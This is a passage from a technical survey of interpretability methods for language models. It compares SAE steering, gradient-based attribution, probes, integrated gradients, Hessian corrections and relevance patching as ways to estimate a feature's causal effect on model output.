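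Better use of activation data doesn't always help. AxBench includes a version of SAE steering that uses labeled texts to find the feature whose activations best distinguish texts with the concept from those without it. This version scored 0.186 at layer 20 and 0.143 at layer 31, almost the same as ordinary SAE steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behavior was not the best way to steer it. But it found that features similar to a probe's direction steered about as well as the top features, so a stronger baseline may not need gradients.

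Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found that attribution only weakly predicted a feature's effect on GPT-2 Small's output. They trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the model's SAE activations, and explained the classifiers' predictions with three attribution methods, including gradient times activation difference. For comparison, they steered the model with each of 116 features and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The size of a feature's attribution had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of its measured effect, and attribution mostly failed to predict the effect's direction.

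These attributions explain the classifiers, not GPT-2, so the result isn't evidence against methods that use the gradient of the model's own output. It is closer to Tiwari and colleagues' finding that a probe and a model can rely on different features.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also found that an attribution method can look better than it is because its scores reflect which features are active. With a linear classifier, attributions for individual sentences had a correlation of 0.41 with the size of ablation effects, compared with −0.27 for attributions averaged over sentences. This advantage disappeared when they included only features active in the sentence, where the correlations were 0.20 and 0.29, respectively. Ablating an inactive feature has no effect, so any score that is zero for inactive features is correct for them. GradSAE's advantage can't come from this alone, because its baseline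 also uses activations from the current prompt.

### What a language model judge adds

A language model judge can grade thousands of open-ended completions, but the results then depend partly on the judge. Scores can also vary widely between runs. When Arad and colleagues ran AxBench without filtering, their score at layer 31 was 0.247 higher than the original result, about three times the 0.083 gained by filtering. They suggest the difference could come from a different sample of instructions or from the instability of using an external language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the judge.

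Two judges can also disagree when they see the same evidence. In *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied the same rules to descriptions of what SAE features do to a model's output, and agreed 87.1% of the time on whether a description passed. Random disagreements mostly add noise to both sides of a comparison, but a judge biases the comparison if it consistently favors something that one method produces more often, such as the inflammatory text in the OpenAI study.

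The removal tests avoid this problem. Shu and colleagues compare the model's answer with a known correct answer, and Tiwari and colleagues compare two logits.

### Steering an output and having caused it

Successfully steering a model with a feature doesn't show how much the feature contributed to the original output. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 when a model gives harmful advice. Ablating it subtracts 3 units along its decoder direction. If steering subtracts 20 units, the extra 17 might be what stops the advice. Steering a separate, aligned model toward the feature gives even less direct evidence, because that model didn't produce the original output.

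Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish features that could cause a completion from features that did. Given that distinction, a ranking based on the gradient alone might have done better than attribution in their steering test, but they did not include one. Their results support using attribution to find candidate features, but don't show how much each candidate contributed to the original completions.

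Mean-ablating the features on the original prompts would test this directly and take about 100 extra forward passes per completion for 100 features.

The output score is even further from past influence, because it amplifies each feature on a neutral prompt where the feature is probably inactive.

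## Why can activation data alone not determine a feature's effect?

Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, no statistic computed from activations and outputs on ordinary prompts determines a feature's effect. This applies to average activation, which is a weak way to find influential features, and to better methods such as correlating each feature's activation with the output or fitting a probe. Ordinary prompts only show how the output changes along the directions in which the model's states vary from prompt to prompt. Ablation and steering usually push the state partly in other directions, where almost any response is compatible with the same data.

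*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general problem with two iron filings, one magnetized and one not. They look, weigh and feel the same, so an observer needs a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, if some activations predict when a model refuses a request, changing them might not change how often it refuses. Something else represented in an earlier layer might affect both the activations and the refusals.

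Guo and colleagues study the attribution of an intervention, averaged over prompts. Let H be the residual stream at the SAE's layer, with the vectors for all tokens after the first joined into one long vector. Let F(H) be the output, and let the edit Δ(H) be the vector that the intervention adds to H. Then

α = average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

where ∇F(H) is the gradient of the output. Steering makes the same edit on every prompt, while the edit in zero ablation varies with the feature's activation. Guo and colleagues subtract the original output from the edited one, which reverses the sign convention used so far. In the figures below, a feature that supports the answer has a negative attribution under ablation.

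### Two models that agree on every prompt

The argument extends an older one about classifiers. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) describes a hypothetical bank that scores loan applicants by gender, income and taxes paid. Everyone pays 40% of their income in tax. One model weights these inputs 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and another weights them 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000.

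The two models give every real applicant the same score. For someone with an income of 2 and taxes of 0.8, the second model adds 400 × 2 and subtracts 1,000 × 0.8, which cancel. If someone edits the application to raise taxes by 0.1 without changing income, the first model's score stays the same and the second model's score falls by 100. Records of real applicants can't show which model the bank uses, because taxes and income never vary separately. Anders and colleagues worried that a bank could choose the second model to hide discrimination, since its gradients make gender look unimportant.

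Proposition 1 of Guo and colleagues applies the same reasoning to edits inside a language model. Let V be the set of all directions that can be built from differences between observed states. Pick one observed state x₁ and any vector ζ at right angles to V, and define a second response function:

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

If x is an observed state, then x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero and the two functions give the same output. Every correlation, rank test, difference in means and probe coefficient is therefore the same for both. The gradient, however, differs by ζ everywhere. If ū is the average edit, the attribution changes from α to

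α + ū · ζ

and the true average effect of the edit changes by the same amount. When ū lies even partly outside V, some choice of ζ makes the attribution any number at all, positive or negative. The data then determine neither the size nor the sign of the effect.

This conclusion depends on which response functions count as possible. Guo and colleagues assume a class of smooth functions that contains F, and in which adding an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) to any member gives another member. Limiting how sharply the functions can curve wouldn't let activation data determine the effect, because adding an affine function doesn't change a function's curvature.

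Training may rule out many of these alternatives, since a trained transformer is not an arbitrary function. But showing that it does requires an assumption that goes beyond the data. For example, assuming that the output is linear and does not depend on any direction outside V would determine the attribution, but the observed prompts do not support that assumption. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, argues that researchers who use causal language should state such assumptions openly, and warns against treating a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as a substitute.

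The proposition applies to conclusions drawn from activations and outputs alone. Researchers who have the model's weights can also run a backward pass, which gives the slope in every direction, including directions in which the activations don't vary across prompts.

The share of a typical edit that lies outside V depends on the number of prompts. Guo and colleagues compare prompts only within groups that share a task, an answer and a length in tokens. The groups in their evaluation data have at most 11 prompts, so V has at most 10 dimensions, while the stream has between 768 and 4,096 dimensions at a single token. For the median feature, over 99.9% of the length of a steering edit lay outside V. This is almost inevitable with so few prompts, and it doesn't show that the same directions would remain outside V with many more. If natural states varied freely in every direction, unlimited data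 could in principle determine the slopes.

### Three reasons a probe can be wrong

Even with plenty of data, the usual statistics can give the wrong estimate of a feature's effect. Guo and colleagues analyze the last-token regression mentioned earlier. This simple probe fits a straight line relating the output to a feature's score, which is the projection of the stream at the last token onto the feature's decoder direction. The predicted effect of an edit is the line's slope, called the probe's coefficient, multiplied by the average change the edit makes to the score. The analysis also covers correlations, because rescaling a correlation gives such a slope.

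Theorem 1 splits the probe's error into three parts:

probe's prediction − attribution = curvature term + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

Let γ be the average gradient and w the weights of the best linear fit of the output to the whole vector H. Let v be the difference in H that accompanies, across natural prompts, a score change as large as the edit's.

1. The attribution is the average of a product, which equals the product of the averages plus a covariance. So α = ū · γ + covariance.
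2. The probe's prediction equals v · w, because the probe attributes to the feature everything that changes along with its score.
3. Subtracting the first from the second, and then adding and subtracting v · γ, gives v · (w − γ) + (v − ū) · γ − covariance.

The first term, v · (w − γ), is the curvature term, which Guo and colleagues call the Stein residual. It compares the slope of a line fitted across prompts with the average slope at each prompt. The two slopes are equal if the output is linear, or if the states follow a normal distribution that varies in every direction. The second term, (v − ū) · γ, is the omitted-variable term. It compares what changes along with the score in natural text with what the edit changes. The covariance is zero for steering, because the edit doesn't vary, but it can be large for ablation.

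Guo and colleagues give an example of each term. The true effects in the table come from applying each edit and recalculating the output.

| Example | Probe's prediction | Attribution | True average effect | Nonzero term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output is x³, x is −1 or 1, edit adds 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Curvature, −2 |
| State is (X, X), output is the second coordinate, edit adds 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 | Omitted variable, 1 |
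| Output is x²/4, x is 0 or 2, edit sets x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Covariance, −0.5 |

In the second example, suppose X is 1 on one prompt and 3 on another. The states are (1, 1) and (3, 3), and the outputs are 1 and 3. A probe on the first coordinate has a coefficient of 1, because the output rises by 2 when the coordinate rises by 2. The probe therefore predicts that adding 1 to the first coordinate will raise the output by 1. Adding 1 changes the states to (2, 1) and (4, 3), but the outputs are still 1 and 3, so the actual effect is 0.

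In the theorem's terms, v is (1, 1) because both coordinates rise together in the data. The edit ū is (1, 0), and the average gradient γ is (0, 1). The omitted-variable term is therefore (0, 1) · (0, 1) = 1, which is the whole error. The example also illustrates Proposition 1, because a model whose output is the *first* coordinate would produce the same data, and the probe's prediction would be correct for that model.

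SAEs can easily produce features that have similar activations but different effects on the output. An SAE may split one concept among several features that tend to be active together, and the later layers may use only one of them. Guo and colleagues found extensive overlap in the features they studied. They estimated that other directions associated with active features accounted for about 99% of the variance in the median feature's score.

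In the third row of the table, the true effect of the ablation is −0.5, so the probe is right and the attribution is twice as large as it should be. This shows a limit of Theorem 1, which describes how far a probe is from the first-order estimate. That estimate can itself be wrong when the output changes nonlinearly. Experiments are needed to determine whether attribution is the better predictor in real models.

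### Features that are rarely active

The covariance between activation and slope matters most for features that are active on few prompts. Suppose a feature's activation is 10 on one prompt in 100 and zero on the others, and the output's slope along the feature's direction is 0.5 on that prompt and zero elsewhere. The average activation is 0.1 and the average slope is 0.005, so their product is 0.0005. But activation times slope is 5 on the one active prompt, which averages to 0.05 over all 100. Multiplying the averages therefore gives an answer 100 times too small.

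Multiplying the average activation by the average slope can also give the wrong sign. Suppose the slope is −0.5 on the active prompt and 0.02 on the other 99. The average slope is about 0.015, because the 99 prompts on which ablation would do nothing outweigh the active one. The product of the averages is therefore positive, while the average of the products is −0.05.

For an ablation at a single token position, Guo and colleagues give the size of the covariance relative to the product of the averages:

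ratio = |correlation of activation and slope| × relative spread of activation × relative spread of slope

The relative spread of a feature's activation is its standard deviation divided by the size of its mean. For a feature with a fixed activation on 1% of prompts and zero on the rest, it is about 10. Rare activity therefore allows a large covariance between activation and slope, but doesn't guarantee one. If the slope is the same on every prompt, the covariance is zero however rarely the feature is active.

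In real SAEs, the covariance was often larger than the product of the averages, as it was for 52% of feature–task pairs in GPT-2, 34% in Gemma-2-2B, 39% in Gemma-2-9B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. Including the covariance reversed the sign of the estimate for 26%, 17%, 18% and 4% of pairs, respectively. In a separate test of features active at the last token on at least 10% of prompts, the covariance was larger than the product for only 3–4% of features in the Gemma models. Guo and colleagues also selected those features differently, but the drop is what we would expect if rare activity explains the large covariances.

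The remedy is to multiply activation by slope on each prompt and average afterward, as the published attribution formulas do.

### How large the gap is in practice

Guo and colleagues tested these ideas on four public models, each with an SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, languages, birthplaces and occupations, giving antonyms and last letters, completing patterns from examples, and doing simple arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others for evaluation. They measured the output as the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations for each task.

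They fitted probes within groups of prompts that share a task, answer and length. Without this restriction, a probe would mostly measure differences between answers and prompt lengths, which accounted for 63–82% of the median coefficient. Most of the analyses use features selected by FDFI, the statistical method used in the earlier "Turkish" example.

| Model | Feature–task pairs | Median attribution as a share of probe coefficient | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation of gradient prediction with true effect |
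|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.97 |

The third column compares the attribution with the probe's coefficient as predictions of the effect of adding one unit of a feature's direction at the last token. At the median, the attribution was only 2.8–4.6% as large as the coefficient. The curvature and omitted-variable terms were each at least about half as large as the coefficient. Most of the coefficient therefore came from other things that vary with the feature across prompts.

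Noise in the coefficients could also make them much larger than the attributions. To check this, Guo and colleagues simulated 20,000 datasets per model, with coefficients and attributions that were equal apart from noise. None of the simulations produced a median ratio as low as the real one. The evidence for individual features is weaker, since only 227 of the 756 pairs had a statistically significant gap.

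The next two columns of the table cover zero ablation of one feature at a time. Predictions from each prompt's own gradient had the same sign as the true effect 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe's results look worse than guessing because Guo and colleagues counted predictions of zero as wrong, including those for features that are inactive at the last token.

The last column shows that the gradient predicted the direction of an effect better than its size. In the two Gemma models, its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the true effect. Its average error was still smaller than the probe's in every model. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the error was 0.082 standard deviations, compared with 0.196 for the probe. Replacing each prompt's gradient with the average over similar prompts made the predictions less accurate in all four models, as expected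 if the covariance matters.

### Testing a probe that covers the whole prompt

Much of the probe's poor performance comes from using only the last token. Guo and colleagues therefore fitted two more probes for each feature, one on its score averaged over the prompt and one on its average activation. This mostly eliminated zero predictions, reducing the share of pairs for which the probe could not register the ablation at all from between 9% and 53%, depending on the model, to at most 2%.

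The averaged probes still exaggerated the effects. The typical attribution was 6–30% of the predicted value. The predictions also had the opposite sign from the attribution for 16–54% of pairs, and for close to half in the Gemma models. Covering more tokens therefore let the probe predict an effect for nearly every feature, but the predictions were still unreliable. This comparison is fairer than the one in the table, although Guo and colleagues designed it after seeing their main results and checked the averaged probes against attributions instead of true effects.

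### From tiny edits to large ones

To test attribution under steering, Guo and colleagues chose the features with the largest probe coefficients, up to 10 per task, and moved the stream a short distance along each feature's direction. For all 380 feature–task pairs, the attribution was closer to the measured effect than the coefficient was. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large.

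The attribution was almost certain to succeed here because the edits were so small that the median change in the answer's probability was less than 0.1%. The result mainly confirms that the gradients were computed correctly and that the coefficients measure something else.

Attribution is less accurate for larger edits. When Guo and colleagues steered FDFI-selected features by each feature's maximum activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 4–24% of pairs. At five times the maximum, this happened for 65–74% of pairs. The attribution was still closer to the actual effect than the coefficient was for at least 95% of pairs, but at that scale a researcher needs to correct for the changing slope or measure the effect directly.

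These results come from one layer per model, so they don't show whether the gap grows or shrinks with depth. The Llama figures are based on only 23 pairs. The answers were short, such as a city, a letter or a number. Behavior that develops over a long completion, such as the misaligned advice in the OpenAI study, could depend on features in ways these tasks don't capture. Guo and colleagues also scored the correct answer whether or not the model would have given it. For three of the models, a second SAE at the same layer gave a similarly small ratio of attribution to coefficient, so the gap doesn't appear to come from one set of features.

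### When activation data find the better features

A statistic that can't measure an effect might still be good enough for choosing features. Guo and colleagues compared six ways of choosing up to 10 features per task, across 28 combinations of model and task. They ablated each set on prompts not used to compute the attributions and measured the average change in the answer's log-probability.

| Alternative method | Combinations where the attribution set had the larger effect |
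|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 28 of 28 |
| Probe coefficient | 28 of 28 |
| Difference in mean activation | 24 of 28 |
| FDFI | 23 of 28 |

In Gemma-2-2B, the FDFI sets changed the log-probability by an average of about 0.72 standard deviations, compared with 0.51 for the attribution sets. Selecting features by their difference in mean activation did about as well as attribution in that model. Across all four models, attribution had a larger average effect than FDFI, but the uncertainty interval for the difference included zero once Guo and colleagues accounted for the choice of tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that attribution selects better features than FDFI.

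As in the GradSAE test, attribution also benefits from using the sign of each feature's effect. Guo and colleagues chose each attribution set to maximize the size of its summed effect. The other methods ignore sign, so their sets can contain features whose effects cancel. Choosing only features whose correlations have the same sign might narrow the gap.

FDFI's success in Gemma-2-2B is consistent with Proposition 1, under which activation data can't guarantee the right answer but may still lead to it. In another example, Tiwari and colleagues found the direction for their truth probe by fitting activations to labels, without using gradients or interventions. When they removed everything along that direction from the stream, the model changed 18.1% of its answers. The probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but they still needed the ablation to find out how much the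 model's answers depended on that direction.

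## Why can a feature look insensitive and still matter when removed?

A gradient gives the slope of the output only at the model's current state. If the output has leveled off there, lowering a feature's activation slightly changes almost nothing, so the feature's output sensitivity is close to zero. Removing the feature completely can still change the output a lot, because the slope may be steeper at lower activations. Researchers call this saturation, and it can make attribution miss features that have a large influence.

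Saturation is common in attention. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that when only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid function of its attention score. The sigmoid of u is 1 / (1 + e^−u), which rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a feature has an activation of z = 2, each unit of activation adds 4 to the score, and the output is the attention weight, sigmoid(4z).

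The weight is currently 0.9997 and its slope is about 0.00134, so the feature's attribution is 2 × 0.00134 = 0.0027. Setting z to zero lowers the weight to 0.5, so the feature's influence is 0.4997, about 186 times its attribution. The slope at zero is 1, which gives an estimate of 2.0, four times too large.

Normalization can cause the same problem, as in the earlier toy example where the full gradient gave 0.09 instead of 3.61.

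### Averaging the slope along the path

Integrated gradients, the method Marks and colleagues mostly used, reduces this problem by averaging the slopes between the two states. If f(z) is the output at activation z, then

influence = f(z) − f(0) = z × (average slope between 0 and z)

This is exact, because the total change in a smooth function is the sum of its slopes over all the tiny steps. In practice, researchers average the slope at a limited number of points. With ten steps in the sigmoid example, the midpoints are 0.1, 0.3 and so on up to 1.9. The slope falls from 0.96 at the first midpoint to 0.002 at the last, and averages 0.2498. Multiplying by 2 gives 0.4997, which matches the true influence to four decimal places.

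To estimate the effect of removing each feature on its own, a researcher has to vary the features one at a time while everything else stays at its original value. Moving all the features together takes only one backward pass per step, but the resulting scores can differ from the effects of removing each feature alone. Suppose the output is the product of two activations, both equal to 2. Removing either feature lowers the output from 4 to 0, so each has an influence of 4. If both activations move to 0 together, the slope for each feature is the other's activation, which averages 1 along the path. Multiplying this slope by the feature's change of 2 gives each feature a score of 2.

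Zhang and Wang (2026) calculate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that integrated gradients with separate paths, using ten steps for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one GPU for each task. Measuring each head's effect exactly takes only 1,024 forward passes. The method therefore doesn't save compute, but it is a useful standard for judging other estimates.

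### Curvature and the reliability score

Zhang and Wang trace the error in attribution to curvature, meaning changes in the slope as the edit proceeds. Let δ be the vector an edit adds to the stream, which for zero ablation is −z_i d_i. Let φ(t) be the output when a fraction t of the edit is in place. The total change in the output is then

φ(1) − φ(0) = φ′(0) + ∫ (1 − t) φ″(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

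The first term is the first-order prediction, g · δ. The second derivative φ″(t) equals δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the output's second derivatives, at that point on the path. If H stayed the same along the whole path, the integral would be half of δᵀHδ, because (1 − t) averages one half. Any change in H goes into a remainder:

change in output = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The error of attribution is the second and third terms together. Reversing the signs to get influence gives

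influence = z_i (g · d_i) − ½ z_i² (d_iᵀHd_i) − remainder

Suppose the Hessian has changed by at most L × t × |δ| after a fraction t of the edit has been made. Then the remainder is at most L|δ|³ / 6. Doubling a feature's activation therefore doubles its attribution, quadruples the curvature term and multiplies the bound on the remainder by eight. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that attribution was often badly wrong when they steered at five times a feature's maximum activation.

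The curvature term can be computed without the full Hessian, which would have almost 590,000 entries for GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream. A first backward pass gives the gradient g. A second backward pass, on the number g · δ, gives the vector Hδ, whose dot product with δ is δᵀHδ. Zhang and Wang call this a Hessian-vector correction.

In the sigmoid example, the correction raises the estimate from 0.0027 to 0.013, still less than 3% of the true influence. The curvature at z = 2 is small, like the slope, and most of the bend in the sigmoid is closer to zero. Zhang and Wang therefore also propose a multi-step version, which divides the edit into K equal parts and recomputes the slope and curvature at the start of each. This reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². With five steps, the estimate in the sigmoid example is 0.476. Ten-step integrated gradients uses the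 same number of backward passes as this five-step version and does better here.

The one-step correction fails in this case, but it does give a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the attribution:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |g · δ|)

A score near zero suggests the slope is stable. A score near 1 means the curvature term is as large as the attribution and could double or cancel it. The sigmoid example has a score of about 4, so a researcher would know not to trust the attribution.

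The score is still based on the original state, so it can miss curvature further along the path. The table below compares the sigmoid example with two other invented outputs, each for a feature with an activation of 2.

| Output | Attribution | Reliability score | One-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid(4z) | 0.0027 | 4.0 | 0.013 | 0.4997 | 0.4997 |
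| sigmoid(4z − 8) | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4997 | 0.4997 |
| The larger of 0 and 1 − z | 0 | Undefined | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the feature is at the steepest point of the sigmoid, where the curvature is zero. The score is perfect even though the attribution is four times too large. In the third row, the output is flat until z falls below 1, so both the slope and the curvature are zero. Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite when the attribution is zero, so their method would flag this feature, but the correction would add nothing. Their theory assumes a smooth output, which rules out corners like the one at z = 1.

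### How much the correction helps

In their main experiments, Zhang and Wang studied attention heads and neurons in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They replaced each component's activation with its value on an altered prompt, such as one with a name swapped, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct token. They compared the estimates with these exact results. Their main measure, top-5 relative error, is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

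| Model and task | Attribution | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | Too expensive |
| GPT-2, comparing years | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
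| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | Too expensive |

The indirect-object task uses prompts like the earlier one about John and Mary. On GPT-2, the five-step correction removed more than four-fifths of the error. On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error, because the edits were so large that the curvature at the starting point poorly matched the curvature along the rest of the path. Using five steps brought the error slightly below that of plain attribution.

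A layer 4 attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words shows how attribution can rank a saturated component too low. The head's true effect on the indirect-object task was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Its attribution estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 heads would have missed it. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32.

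The errors on factual prompts stayed above 40% in both Gemma models, and it isn't clear that curvature explains them. With enough steps, integrated gradients with separate paths should converge on the exact effect, but on Pythia-410M its error was 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.47% with 35. Zhang and Wang do not explain this. The output may change very abruptly at some point on the path, or the estimates and the exact measurements may differ for a reason unrelated to the number of steps.

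The claim that the correction takes little compute also has a problem. Zhang and Wang describe computing the corrections for all components together, in two backward passes per prompt. But if δ includes changes to every component, the result for each one also includes its interactions with all the others, which play no part when a researcher edits it alone. In a follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that for the median head in Qwen3-8B, the combined size of these interactions was 77 times that of the head's own curvature.

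Computing the correction separately for each component avoids this mixing, but takes one forward pass and two backward passes, while an exact measurement takes only one forward pass. On one task, Zhang and colleagues found that a single Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact measurements, partly because they ran the exact measurements in batches. For individual features, removing the feature and rerunning the model is usually faster and more accurate than correcting the estimate.

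### Finding the estimates that need checking

The reliability score may be more useful than the correction, because it can show which features to measure exactly. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its error was more than 50% of the true effect. At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components, with a recall of 89% and a precision of 36%. Out of 1,000 components, it would flag 400, of which about 144 would have bad estimates and 256 would be false alarms. It would miss about 18 bad estimates.

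The score was less accurate for components with very small edits or very small effects. Over all components in Pythia-410M, it had a 70% chance of ranking a bad estimate above a good one, compared with 50% for guessing. When Zhang and Wang divided the components into quarters by the size of the edit or of the true effect, this chance was above 97% in every quarter except the lowest, in all the models they tested.

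Correcting only the flagged components can preserve most of the benefit. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, correcting those flagged at a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the gain from correcting everything, with 28% of the computation. Results at the 0.3 threshold are less consistent. In a separate analysis of Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang report that this threshold flagged only 7% of components, instead of 40%, and that correcting those lowered the median error by only 10%. They do not explain why the flagged share differs, so a threshold from one experiment may not carry over to another, even for the same model.

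### Does this apply to SAE features?

Zhang and Wang tested SAE features only in an appendix, where plain attribution was already very accurate. They used 50 indirect-object prompts and SAEs with 24,576 features on layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 small. About 2,500 features per layer had a measurable effect.

| Layer | Average error, attribution | Average error, one-step correction | Correlation of attribution with exact effect |
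|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000048 | 0.000009 | 0.9999 |
| 9 | 0.000669 | 0.000097 | 0.9996 |

The correction removed 81–86% of the error, but the error was already small. This small error is consistent with the paper's remark elsewhere that an SAE's encoder adds a source of curvature whose size is still unknown, since that curvature affects only edits made before the encoder.

The first feature in the earlier toy autoencoder shows the difference. Its value before the ReLU was −0.6, so its activation was 0. Adding 1 to the stream along the feature's encoder column raises both this value and the activation to 0.4. The gradient predicts no change because the ReLU is flat at −0.6. This edit comes before the encoder, and the encoder's threshold causes the error. If a researcher instead sets the activation to 0.4 directly, the linear decoder adds exactly 0.4 times the feature's direction to the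 stream, so any curvature comes from the later layers.

Zero ablation, mean ablation and steering change the residual stream after the encoder, so the encoder's threshold doesn't affect their accuracy. It matters when a researcher estimates how changing an earlier layer or the prompt would alter a feature's activation. Zhang and Wang describe their SAE features as parts of the residual stream, which suggests they made their edits on the decoder side.

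Zhang and Wang found a similar pattern in neurons. In Pythia-410M, attribution had a median error of 35.2% for edits to a neuron's value before its activation function and 4.3% for edits after it. The correction lowered these errors to 11.7% and 4.0%.

The near-perfect correlations may not hold for the features researchers care about most. Guo and colleagues' ablations gave lower correlations, down to about 0.6 in the Gemma models. They ablated each feature at nearly every token of the prompt, while most features in Zhang and Wang's test probably changed the stream only slightly. A correlation over thousands of features also depends mainly on the few with the largest effects, so it can be close to 1 even if the estimates for many weaker features are badly wrong. The appendix gives no relative errors for individual features and covers only one small model and one task.

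### Changing the gradient itself

Other remedies change how the backward pass treats the parts of the model that cause the largest errors. Kramár and colleagues proposed an early version in 2024. To deal with saturated attention, they recompute the softmax exactly for each changed query or key, and use the gradient only for the computation after the softmax. In the sigmoid example, this gives the true change in the attention weight, 0.4997. They would then multiply that change by the output's slope with respect to the weight. For all queries and keys together, the extra step takes less compute than two forward passes.

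Attribution can also miss a component when later layers cancel most of its direct effect, because a small error in estimating either part can hide the effect that remains. Suppose a component adds 10 to the output directly and later layers subtract 9, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the later layers' response by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When the gradient through the opposing layer is blocked, the two parts no longer cancel. This method takes one backward pass per layer.

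On a factual prompt in Pythia-12B, many of the components that attribution missed were queries and keys whose attention weights changed a lot, and recomputing the softmax accounted for most of the improvement. Blocking layers helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tended to be specific to a prompt. A statistical check, which replaces random groups of the remaining components, gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect the method could still have missed.

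Zhang and Wang argue that fixes of this kind are too local. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network's response to a neuron was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. When they tested Pythia-410M, the method of Kramár and colleagues lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the one-step correction lowered it to 1.0%. This comparison is weak evidence about the original method, because Zhang and Wang had to write their own version and describe it as linearizing the softmax, which Kramár and colleagues recompute exactly.

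*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with coefficients from an older method for explaining neural networks. It treats the normalization scale as a constant, as the frozen-path methods do. For an activation function, it replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input. GELU, a common activation function, shows why this can help. At an input of −0.75, GELU's output is −0.170 and its slope is only 0.0008. Setting the input to zero raises the output by 0.170, but the slope predicts a rise of 0.0006. Multiplying the ratio, 0.227, by the 0.75 change in input gives the correct 0.170. The ratio is only an approximation for a change to some other value, or for the effect on the model's final output.

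Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared relevance patching with attribution in eight models on 100 indirect-object prompts. For the outputs of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact measurements was 0.006 for attribution and 0.956 for relevance patching. Relevance patching had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons and a slightly lower one in the other (0.962 against 0.979 for attention outputs in GPT-2 small). In Qwen2-7B, its correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62. The experiments left the gradient through attention patterns unchanged, so they did not address saturated attention.

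Researchers tested relevance patching on SAE features in Pythia-70M, using a subject-verb agreement task. They kept the features with the highest scores, mean-ablated everything else, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Relevance patching found sets of features about as good as those found by ten-step integrated gradients, with one backward pass instead of ten. This supports using relevance patching to select features, but the test didn't measure the error in any single feature's score.

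### Learning the error from exact measurements

On a single prompt, attribution often errs in the same direction for many components. Zhang and colleagues therefore exactly measure a small sample of components spread evenly over the attribution ranking, then add the median error to every estimate they haven't checked. If the errors in a sample of five are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.90, the median is 0.03, and the single large error has no effect on it.

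In the main experiments, they allowed 256 exact measurements per layer, using 64 for the sample and the rest to check the components with the largest attributions. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with spending the same time checking only the largest attributions. The sample has to be representative. When they computed the median from the components with the largest attributions instead, the shift made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

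They also timed several methods on 30 indirect-object prompts. The error here is the total over all 14,336 neurons in a layer, as a percentage of the total size of their effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution alone | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Exact checks of the largest attributions | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| One-step Hessian correction of 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 |
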